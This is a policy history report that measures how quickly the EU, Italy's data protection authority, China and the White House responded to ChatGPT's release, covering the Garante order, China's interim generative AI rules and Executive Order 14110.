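# How fast governments responded to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

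## What was new on 30 November 2022, and how can a response lag be measured?

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed messages in ordinary language, free on the web. Over the next year or so, European regulators took up complaints about it, committees of the US Congress held hearings on AI, President Biden signed an executive order, the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, and the European Union rewrote a law on AI that it had been preparing since 2021. This is one of the few recent cases that show how quickly governments react when a technology suddenly looks far more capable than they had assumed. Their response can be judged slow or quick, depending on where the count begins and which action ends it.

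### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT runs on a large language model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, describes such a model as a mathematical function. It takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. The units are actually "tokens", pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The program picks a token, adds it to the string and runs the function again. Repeating this produces a paragraph or an essay. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training.

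Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, they have the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust its weights when it predicts wrongly. The resulting model only predicts text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to give useful replies. OpenAI (2022) described this stage for ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both user and assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot's weights so that its answers scored higher. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

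OpenAI had already used the method on InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions. In the launch post, it described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, with slight differences in how the data was collected. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT was long-winded, changed its answers in response to small changes in wording, and sometimes wrote plausible nonsense or complied with harmful requests.

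OpenAI did not expect much of the release, which it labelled a "research preview". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an early demo of what's possible" in a short thread announcing it (Willison, 2025). Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023).

### How fast it spread

The real number was at least ten times that. Two figures for ChatGPT's early growth are cited almost everywhere, and they differ a good deal in quality.

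The better figure is a million users in five days. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, looked for its origin and found only a tweet by Altman, which was imprecise and came from someone with a product to promote. Chatterji and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2025. They went through OpenAI's usage records and reported more than one million registered users by 5 December 2022, which is day 5 if the release is day 0. There is no particular reason to doubt this number, but it still comes from the company, and it counts registrations, including people who signed up and never came back.

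The second figure, 100 million users after two months, is much less certain. Fortune (2023) and many other outlets took it from a research note that the Swiss bank UBS published on 1 February 2023, day 63, using web traffic estimates from Similarweb. A Reuters report that ran as Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) gives an average of 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double December's level. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, reports another figure from the note, 123 million unique visitors a month, up 116 per cent on the month before. That implies about 57 million for the first month, and Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* gives the same number. These figures are consistent, but they all come from one note. The number of unique visitors can also exceed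 the number of people, because someone who uses a laptop and a phone can be counted twice.

Using OpenAI's records, Chatterji and colleagues put the number of logged-in weekly users above 100 million only after a full year. That is compatible with the January figure, since weekly counts run lower than monthly ones, but many of January's visitors probably tried ChatGPT without making a habit of it. Message volume from the earliest users declined somewhat during 2023 before rising again.

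The UBS analysts wrote only that in twenty years they could not recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app. They compared ChatGPT with TikTok, which took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. Korzekwa found a faster case in Pokémon GO, a 2016 mobile game that reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, against his figure of 61 days for ChatGPT. Downloads somewhat overstate the game's use, because not everyone who downloads an app uses it. The game also had months of publicity before its release, whereas Korzekwa could find no news article that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch. For a study of government responses, this lack of publicity matters more than whether ChatGPT set a record. Ministries had no public build-up to warn them, and within a few weeks tens of millions of people, on any of these estimates, seem to have tried ChatGPT.

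### Capability and visibility

Much of what those people saw was old. A capability leap (a large, rapid increase in what AI systems can do) may come well before the public notices it. OpenAI had offered developers a weaker predecessor of ChatGPT's model since 2020, and close relatives of the model for some months.

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta for GPT-3, the large language model from which ChatGPT's model descends. Customers used it through an API, which let their own programs send text to the model and receive text back. They had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each app before it could go live. By March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, and any developer in a supported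 country could sign up. ChatGPT was released 377 days later, using a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022.

In January 2023 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman why ChatGPT had surprised people so much. He said he did not really know, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The model had been in OpenAI's API for perhaps ten months, and he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot on it, but developers "wouldn't quite do it" even though the company kept urging them to. One commenter on the transcript objected that, as they remembered it, OpenAI had long disallowed most of the interesting uses of chatbots. OpenAI's 2020 announcement gives the objection some support, because it described open-ended applications, those that generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts, as especially open to misuse, and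 a chatbot for the general public is a very open-ended application. OpenAI was therefore partly responsible for the delay between the capability and its public appearance.

On day 0, the price fell to zero, users no longer needed programming skill, and the company itself offered the kind of product it had treated warily when others offered it. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, emphasize the interface, which turned AI from an abstract concept and a tool for experts into something anyone could play with. The interface cannot be the whole explanation, because training on dialogue also improved the product by letting users ask follow-up questions and get sensible answers. But an official could already have learned roughly what such models could do in the spring of 2022 by opening an account.

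The larger step in ability came with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 (day 104). The company reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar examination, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. This is only one test, and the company's own, but it gives an idea of the size of the improvement. At first only paying subscribers and selected developers could use GPT-4, so its release was less visible than ChatGPT's, although the model was more capable.

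### The pacing problem

Complaints that law falls behind technology are much older than ChatGPT, and scholars of regulation call this lag the "pacing problem". Reuel and Undheim use the definition of Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2019 that regulatory systems fail to have suitable measures in place "by the time new applications of fast-moving technologies begin to affect society".

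Procedure causes part of the lag. Consultations, reviews and votes take time, and legislatures have them for good reasons, including due process and legal certainty. Reuel and Undheim observe that lawmakers also tend to pass a statute and then leave it alone for five or ten years, or for good. They see a further difficulty with AI because most of the expertise sits in companies with interests of their own, and what outsiders learn can be out of date within months. They recommend "adaptive governance", meaning binding rules that are regularly revised, but concede that this may leave companies unsure what the law requires and give them more chances to bend it.

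The claim is plausible but hard to test without a number. A long delay is also not always bad. If a technology does not change for three years, a law that takes three years to write will still fit it. Delay becomes a problem when the technology changes during the drafting, as it did here. A government that began work on a measure for ChatGPT in December 2022 had to deal with GPT-4 by the middle of March 2023. To say more than that, one has to break the delay into parts and measure them.

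### Recognition, decision, implementation

Economists have long studied response lags in stabilisation policy, the use of taxes, public spending and interest rates to smooth out booms and recessions. In 1948 the American economist Milton Friedman divided the lag into three parts: the time before anyone recognises the need for action, the time between recognition and action, and the time between the action and its effects. Economists came to call the first two together the "inside lag", because this time passes inside government, and the third the "outside lag". Friedman worried that a remedy for a recession might arrive during the recovery and do harm.

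The scheme applies to AI policy with small changes. The response lag is the time between a capability becoming visible and a given government action. The recognition lag is the part that passes before senior decision-makers treat the matter as a priority, and the decision lag runs from then until a measure is adopted. The implementation lag, Friedman's third part, runs from adoption to the first practical effect on a developer. Suppose a cabinet first discusses chatbots seriously on day 60, a regulator issues an order on day 120, and a company changes its product on day 150. The recognition lag is 60 days, the decision lag is another 60, and the implementation lag is 30. The response lag to the order is 120 days, and the total time to the product change is 150.

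Some parts of a response lag are easier to measure than others. Adoption can be dated from a signed official record. Recognition has no comparable record, so historians have to infer it from the first high-level meeting, speech or request for staff. The end of the implementation lag depends on what counts as an effect, since a company may file a form long before it changes anything a user would notice.

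Another difficulty is that nobody settles the dates of leaps in AI. Friedman's successors mostly avoid this problem because, in the United States, a committee of economists decides after the fact in which month a recession began.

### Where the clock starts

President Biden, for example, signed Executive Order 14110, his order on AI, on 30 October 2023 (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024, *Securing the Future of GenAI*). That date fixes the end of the response lag, so the lag's length depends only on the start date chosen.

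| Start of the clock | Date | Days to the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in private beta | 11 June 2020 | 1,236 |
| GPT-3 without a waiting list | 18 November 2021 | 711 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 334 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 230 |

The longest lag is more than five times the shortest. (Altman's "ten months" would add a further start in early 2022 and a lag of some 640 days, though his recollection is too vague for a proper count.)

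Each starting date measures something different. Counting from GPT-3 tests whether a government that was watching the technology could have moved before the public did. That is a fair question, but the GPT-3 of 2020 was weaker than the system behind ChatGPT, so the 1,236 days include a long period when there was less to respond to. Counting from GPT-4 makes sense if the officials who wrote the order were mainly worried about the newest models, but it leaves out 104 days when they had already seen a striking public demonstration. Counting from ChatGPT measures what a government does once a leap is plain to everybody, including the government itself. This count leaves out the 902 days between GPT-3's private beta and ChatGPT, when the information was available to anyone who looked. It is still the most natural start for studying how governments respond to a visible leap, provided that readers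 don't take 334 days to be the time since the technology first existed.

Some governments had made AI regulation a priority long before day 0, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, 588 days before ChatGPT. In the United States, the White House had just published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary guidelines on automated decisions that affect people's rights, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was circulating a draft framework for managing AI risks. China had adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes and other synthetic media in 2022. A government with such a text had already got through part of the recognition lag, at least for AI in general. But these texts did not necessarily suit a general-purpose chatbot. The Commission's proposal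 sorted AI systems by their use, and a model that people could use for almost anything did not fit.

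## How many days passed before governments acted, and who acted first?

The earliest government action after ChatGPT's release came on 6 December 2022 (day 6), when the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted its common position on the proposed AI Act. The timing was coincidental, not a response to ChatGPT. The first binding act aimed at ChatGPT itself came on day 120, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

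The table covers the main steps up to the political deal on the AI Act. An action counts as binding if somebody could face legal consequences for ignoring it.

| Date | Day | Actor | Action | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | 6 | Council of the EU | Common position on the AI Act | No, a negotiating position |
| 30 March 2023 | 120 | Italian data protection authority | Order against OpenAI over ChatGPT | Yes |
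| 11 April 2023 | 132 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Draft rules on generative AI | No, a draft |
| 24 April 2023 | 145 | UK government | Taskforce on foundation models announced | No |
| 4 May 2023 | 155 | White House | Meeting with chief executives of AI companies | No |
| 16 May 2023 | 167 | US Senate subcommittee | Hearing with Sam Altman | No |
| 7 June 2023 | 189 | UK government | AI safety summit announced | No |
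| 14 June 2023 | 196 | European Parliament | Vote on its position on the AI Act | No, a negotiating position |
| 13 July 2023 | 225 | Seven Chinese government bodies | Final rules on generative AI published | Yes, from 15 August |
| 21 July 2023 | 233 | White House and seven companies | Voluntary commitments | No |
| 15 August 2023 | 258 | Seven Chinese government bodies | Rules on generative AI in force | Yes |
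| 30 October 2023 | 334 | President Biden | Executive Order 14110 | Yes, mainly on federal agencies |
| 30 October 2023 | 334 | G7 governments | Code of conduct for AI developers | No |
| 1 November 2023 | 336 | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration at the Bletchley summit | No |
| 8 December 2023 | 373 | European Parliament and Council | Provisional deal on the AI Act | Not yet |

The list leaves out texts that officials had largely written before ChatGPT, such as the American framework for managing AI risks, which appeared in January 2023. Even so, there is a long gap between day 6 and day 120, and then seven of the fifteen entries fall within eleven weeks. GPT-4 came out on day 104, shortly before these seven, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone whether governments reacted slowly to ChatGPT or quickly to GPT-4.

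Governments issued only three binding measures in this period: the Italian order, the Chinese rules and the American executive order. The Italian order came first, issued by a regulator under a law already in force. Announcements, meetings and hearings followed between days 145 and 189. China published new rules under existing statutes on day 225, and companies made promises on day 233. The executive order and the two international texts came within three days of one another, eleven months after the release. A new statute took longest. On day 373 the EU had only a provisional agreement on one, which Parliament and Council still had to adopt formally.

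How quickly governments acted seems to have depended more on how much new text officials had to write and how many of them had to agree on it than on whether the measure was binding. One person signed the Italian order, which was binding and came first. The AI Act needed a majority in Parliament and a deal with the governments of 27 countries.

Discussion of AI increased faster than legislation did. The 2024 edition of the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University, reports 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74 per cent. This is decent evidence that legislators' attention to AI grew, but the figures are annual, so they don't show in which month it grew. Mentions had also been rising for years before ChatGPT, and a mention may be anything from a serious debate to a passing remark.

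The G7's code of conduct, for example, came fairly quickly because it was voluntary and carried no penalties. The leaders of the seven large democracies met in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023 and asked their ministers to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year, which officials called the Hiroshima AI process. On 30 October, about five months later, the governments published a set of guiding principles and a code with eleven recommended actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Developers should, for instance, test their systems before and after release, report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft, and work on ways for people to recognise AI-generated material. Much of this resembled what companies had promised the White House in July.

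### Italy's emergency order

On 20 March 2023 (day 110), a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed the leak and said that paying subscribers' names, e-mail addresses and some payment card details might also have been visible. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry on its own initiative in response to press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the case. On 30 March (day 120), the authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an emergency order.

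He relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, including temporarily, while an investigation is under way. The Garante's own rules also saved some time. Its four-member board normally decides, but in urgent cases the president may act alone if the board ratifies the measure at a meeting within thirty days. The board ratified this measure on 8 April.

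OpenAI's lack of a recognised base in the EU in March 2023 also made it easier for the Garante to act quickly. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" arrangement, a company with a base in the EU deals chiefly with the authority of the country where that base is. Because OpenAI had none, the Garante did not have to hand the case to another country's authority or wait for one to act. Italy became the first European country to block the chatbot, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023).

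The authority gave four grounds, which Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out:

- OpenAI did not inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which made the processing inaccurate.
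- OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but nothing checked a user's age, and younger children could receive unsuitable answers.

In its English statement, carried in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the Garante offered its own evidence for the third ground, citing tests in which ChatGPT's information did not always match the facts.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. Stanzione had forbidden OpenAI to process the data of people in Italy. This was not formally a ban on ChatGPT, but a chatbot with user accounts can hardly operate without processing its users' data, so OpenAI blocked access from the country.

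### How the service came back

OpenAI offered the Garante a meeting on 3 April, and its senior managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April. The company wrote on 6 and 7 April to ask the Garante to lift the order. The Garante responded with a second order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which listed nine measures and their deadlines.

OpenAI had to carry out seven of them by 30 April. It had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and show users the notice before they registered. It had to let people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, erased. It also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It could instead ask for consent or claim a "legitimate interest",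 a GDPR ground that requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. If it chose legitimate interest, it had to give users an easy way to opt out. Finally, it had to ask users in Italy for their age.

The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan for verifying ages properly by 31 May and start the system by 30 September.

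The Garante would suspend the ban only once OpenAI had met the first seven demands. On 28 April, day 149, OpenAI reported that it had complied and reopened the service (ANSA, 2023, citing the Garante's statement). This was 29 days after the order. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* wrongly dates ChatGPT's return to 11 April.

OpenAI's changes were real but modest. It published an explanation of its training practices and gave European users a form for objecting or asking for erasure. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis and let users opt out of training. New users had to enter a date of birth, though a child could type a false one, and existing users had to confirm that they were over 13 and, if they were minors, that they had a parent's consent. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements, and meanwhile directed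 people to an e-mail address or the objection and erasure form. It reported no change to the underlying model. The order protected only people in Italy, but some of the improvements reached people throughout Europe and beyond.

Relations between OpenAI and the Garante worsened again over the later measures. As its information campaign, OpenAI cited an interview its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had given to *La Repubblica*, and advertisements in two newspapers. The Garante objected strongly on 18 May because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. For age verification, OpenAI announced at the end of September that it would use an outside firm, Yoti, which could check an identity document or estimate a person's age from a selfie.

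### The fine and the Rome court

The ordinary investigation continued for nineteen months after the emergency order. The Garante notified OpenAI of its charges in January 2024 and fined the company €15 million on 2 November 2024 (day 703). It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly, had lacked age checks and had not run the campaign as required. It also ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media.

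By then Ireland's Data Protection Commission had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base, on 15 February 2024. OpenAI had set up the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, a few days before the emergency order. OpenAI challenged the fine. Rome's court of first instance suspended it in March 2025, on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision altogether on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

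The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and she did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. She relied largely on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the national authorities coordinate, under which pending cases move to the new lead authority when a company acquires a base in the EU. The Garante had argued that this applied only to ongoing breaches, and it had sent material on those to Dublin while keeping the breaches it considered finished. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction and noted that other authorities with cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland. Because the questions were new, each side bore its own costs.

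Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presents the judgment as transferring the case to the Irish authority, which will presumably take it up. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. In their view, the Irish authority's competence derives from OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist at the time of the alleged breaches. If they are right, a company could launch across Europe without a base, set one up during the investigations, and leave no authority able to punish what it did before then.

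Their argument seems strongest for the unreported data leak. The GDPR gives companies 72 hours to report a breach, so the deadline passed on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary. Still, the Board's opinion expressly provides for the transfer of pending cases, and it would be odd to transfer cases to an authority that could do nothing with them. A higher court may have to settle the matter. PPC Land noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation.

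None of this undid the emergency order of 2023. The judge also mentioned that the exceptions to the one-stop shop include the power of national authorities to take provisional measures in urgent cases. At the start of 2025, the Garante limited the processing of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). In 2023, Italy obtained changes to ChatGPT within a month through a provisional measure, but it has so far obtained nothing from the slower procedure meant to determine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

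### China's rules on generative AI

On 11 April, the day the Garante listed its nine measures, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules on generative AI. It accepted comments until 10 May and published the final text on 13 July, 93 days after the draft. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* describes that gap as a "mere few months". The rules came into force on 15 August.

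ChatGPT was not officially available in China, and the draft concerned its new domestic counterparts. The search company Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March, and the e-commerce group Alibaba presented Tongyi Qianwen the day the draft came out. The CAC could therefore write its conditions before most of these products were open to everyone, whereas the Garante had to intervene in a service that already had many users.

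The CAC could also build on earlier rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms required services that could influence public opinion to register their algorithms with the CAC and assess the security risks. The rules on synthetic media, in force from 10 January 2023, covered chatbots in principle and required companies to label certain content and verify users' identities. The CAC therefore already had a registry, a procedure for security assessments and staff who knew both, so the new rules could refer to the existing registry and procedure instead of creating new ones.

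The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) could also take legal force quickly. According to their opening article, they rest on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so government departments could issue them without a vote in the legislature. Calling them "interim" probably made agreement easier as well, since it showed that the authorities expected to revise them.

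During the three months between draft and final text, the CAC and its partners softened the rules considerably.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products that serve the public | Services to the public; exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Training data | Companies guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies take effective measures to improve these qualities |
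| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Companies retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Companies correct the model, with no fixed period |
| Security assessment and registration | All services to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No amounts of their own; existing laws apply |

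Some of this loosening made technical sense. No developer could guarantee that every sentence in a body of text the size of much of the web was true. Any language model will also sometimes get facts wrong, so no chatbot could have complied with a literal reading of the draft.

Worry about competition from the United States probably also contributed to the softening. American companies had taken the public lead with ChatGPT and GPT-4, and in October 2022 the US government had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. At the end of April 2023, during the consultation, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of general artificial intelligence along with its risks. The final rules gave development and security equal weight and added passages encouraging innovation and shared computing resources. The CAC had published the draft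 alone, but the heads of the economic planning commission and the ministries responsible for science and industry, which exist largely to promote growth and technology, also signed the final version. This evidence is circumstantial. The agencies did not publish their deliberations, so it is unclear how much of the softening came from rivalry and how much from companies pointing out what they could not do.

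The final measures kept the draft's main political requirements. Chatbots still had to uphold "core socialist values" and could not produce content that threatened the state or national unity. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, describe the measures as directed at services for the public and particularly concerned with content safety. A company could experiment with a model internally more or less freely, but had to meet the CAC's requirements once the public could use it.

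### Were these fast responses to a capability?

Both were fast by the usual standards of regulation, but it is less clear that either responded to what ChatGPT could do. The Italian order came 120 days after ChatGPT's release and ten days after the bug that prompted the inquiry. The omissions in OpenAI's privacy notices and the lack of age checks had existed since the release. The complaint about training data concerned an older practice, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 on text from the web. The Garante had already imposed a similar limitation on Replika, a companion chatbot, on 2 February 2023 (day 64), chiefly out of concern for children and vulnerable people. It was clearly alert to chatbots by then, and the bug gave it a pressing reason to look at the largest one.

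China's draft likewise came only 26 days after Baidu presented Ernie Bot, and it continued a policy of controlling online content that long predated generative AI. The authorities had finished their rules on synthetic media days before ChatGPT came out. Chatbots gave censors a new problem, since nobody can inspect answers beforehand when each one is written fresh for the user. The CAC responded by making the company responsible for the output and extending its duties to the training data.

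There is a reasonable case that both authorities were, in a sense, responding to something new. ChatGPT leaked so many people's conversations because the model's abilities had made it useful to so many people. It also made false statements about real people because of the way language models generate text, and when the Garante demanded corrections, it exposed a technical problem that OpenAI could not solve in a month.

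But neither the Garante nor the CAC had to find out how capable the models were. They could act early because they already knew what they objected to. A weaker chatbot with the same audience would have broken the same privacy rules and raised the same worries about forbidden content. The Chinese rules would not have applied to even a much stronger one if it had stayed in a laboratory. Officials in Washington were worried about what the next models might be able to do, and they had no existing offence to charge anyone with.

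## Why did the White House need eleven months to issue an executive order?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's release. AI took three to four months to become a priority for the people around him, and deciding what to do about it took another seven or eight. During those later months, White House staff first obtained promises from the leading AI companies and then wrote an order that fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. They also had to find a law that let the president impose requirements on AI developers, because no existing rule clearly covered the danger that worried them.

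### Three to four months to recognition

The White House had worked on AI before ChatGPT, and had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights less than two months before its release. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, told the Washington AI Network podcast in 2024 that AI had been a priority since 2021. But in June 2023, several people who had advised the White House on AI told CNN's Jeremy Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that they had worried about how little attention it was paying. Both accounts may be accurate. The president's science office had a policy on AI, but his closest staff had other concerns, and the recognition lag ended only when they took up AI.

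On 16 February 2023 (day 78), Biden signed an order on racial equity in which he told agencies, among other things, to root out bias in the AI they used. The order continued the work of the Blueprint and had little to do with chatbots.

Jeff Zients became Biden's chief of staff that same month. Several people familiar with the work credited him with speeding it up, and one senior official called him an "accelerator". According to Diamond, his office steered meetings of senior officials on AI two to three times a week starting sometime in the spring, and AI came up regularly in the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's top advisers. These discussions are probably the best evidence of recognition, because people at that level have little time to spare. Nobody has published the date of the first meeting.

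Most accounts instead cite a demonstration in the Oval Office. An aide asked ChatGPT to summarise *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, and then turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden had joked about the case with Springsteen at an awards ceremony some weeks earlier. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, recalled in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) that Biden immediately asked how people would use the technology, what the risks were and what other countries were doing. Biden also saw faked videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, ABC News, 2023).

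WIRED (2024) dates the demonstration to March 2023, but CNN dates it to early April. April looks more likely because Diamond wrote within about three months of the event, ABC News also gives April, and WIRED itself puts the order "six months later", which does not fit a March meeting.

The choice of marker changes the division of the 334 days, though not enormously.

| Marker of recognition | Date | Recognition lag (days) | Decision lag (days) |
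|---|---|---|---|
| Zients becomes chief of staff | February 2023 | 63 to 90 | 244 to 271 |
| Demonstration, as WIRED dates it | March 2023 | 91 to 121 | 213 to 243 |
| Demonstration, as CNN dates it | 1 to 10 April 2023 | 122 to 131 | 203 to 212 |
| Meeting with chief executives | 4 May 2023 | 155 | 179 |

AI seems to have become a White House priority in March, the month GPT-4 came out. Diamond writes that by the time Biden told his aides AI should be a top priority, this had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks. The demonstration is the closest of the other possible markers, but it probably confirmed a decision more than it prompted one. Zients's arrival is too early, because a new chief of staff does not make AI a priority just by taking office. The May meeting is too late, because somebody had already decided to hold it.

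### Promises before rules

On 4 May (day 155) Vice President Harris and nine senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House's summary (2023) lists three main topics: how open the companies were about their systems, how to test whether those systems were safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The participants agreed to keep talking but decided nothing else. Biden dropped in and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

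Buchanan pointed out that nuclear weapons and space flight had much stronger roots in government, whereas private companies had developed modern AI. The White House therefore had to learn a good deal from the companies it meant to oversee, which helps explain why the process took time.

The talks led to the voluntary commitments of 21 July (day 233), which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to:

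- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report security flaws;
- develop watermarks or other means of telling users that AI made a piece of content;
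- publish what their systems can and cannot do, and what people should not use them for;
- give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last item barely restrains anyone. The first and third matter more because they concern what a company does before the public sees a model.

The seven companies made these promises 78 days after the first meeting. The promises came before the order because they required only the companies' consent, not a statute or formal consultation, though officials did consult twenty foreign governments. The companies also had reasons to agree. Most of the leading ones were publicly asking for regulation, though they wanted different kinds and had different motives. In June, officials had told Diamond to expect the commitments in July, and they arrived on time.

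The White House got the companies' promises quickly, but nobody was required to check that they were kept. One official had assured CNN that the government would use "appropriate methods" to make companies live up to their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study that scored each company's public record against the promises, found that no such mechanism was ever set up. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored 13 per cent. A low score may partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since the researchers could count only what a company had made public. They also found much of the wording so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping a promise. Buchanan argued in defence that the promises were made to the public as well as the president. He noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published long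 reports on their testing with each major release.

### A summer of drafting that ran into autumn

In June officials also told CNN to expect executive orders that summer. On 21 July the White House said it was "currently developing" one. Biden signed it 101 days later, more than a month after summer ended.

None of the participants' accounts explains the delay, but they show how much work the staff had taken on. Officials were listing existing regulations that might apply to AI and looking for gaps. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, counts two Cabinet meetings and two meetings of the president's science advisory council on the subject. Trade unions and civil rights groups, both important Democratic allies, pressed for measures against harms that AI was already causing. One former official said that the use of AI by police and border agencies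 was among the hardest questions inside the government.

Barack Obama also took part. He and Biden discussed AI over lunch in June, and Obama then spoke to company leaders, academics, campaigners and members of Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) reports that both men's offices confirmed he had been involved for months. It is unclear how much he changed the order. The accounts come from aides to the two presidents, who had good reason to credit him generously, and they do not identify a passage he was responsible for.

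The order's breadth seems the most likely cause of the delay. It covers safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and relations with other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, and Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counts 150 requirements. An agency that is about to receive a task and a deadline will want to read the draft, and usually to change it. If Biden had only wanted to make developers report on their models, the order could have been a few pages long and he could perhaps have signed it in the summer, but the civil rights groups would have had little reason to support it.

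Officials later gave rather different accounts of the pace Biden wanted. Zients recalled Biden telling him they could not move "at a normal government pace". A White House official told ABC News that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed, given the importance of the policy. Biden may have said both at different times.

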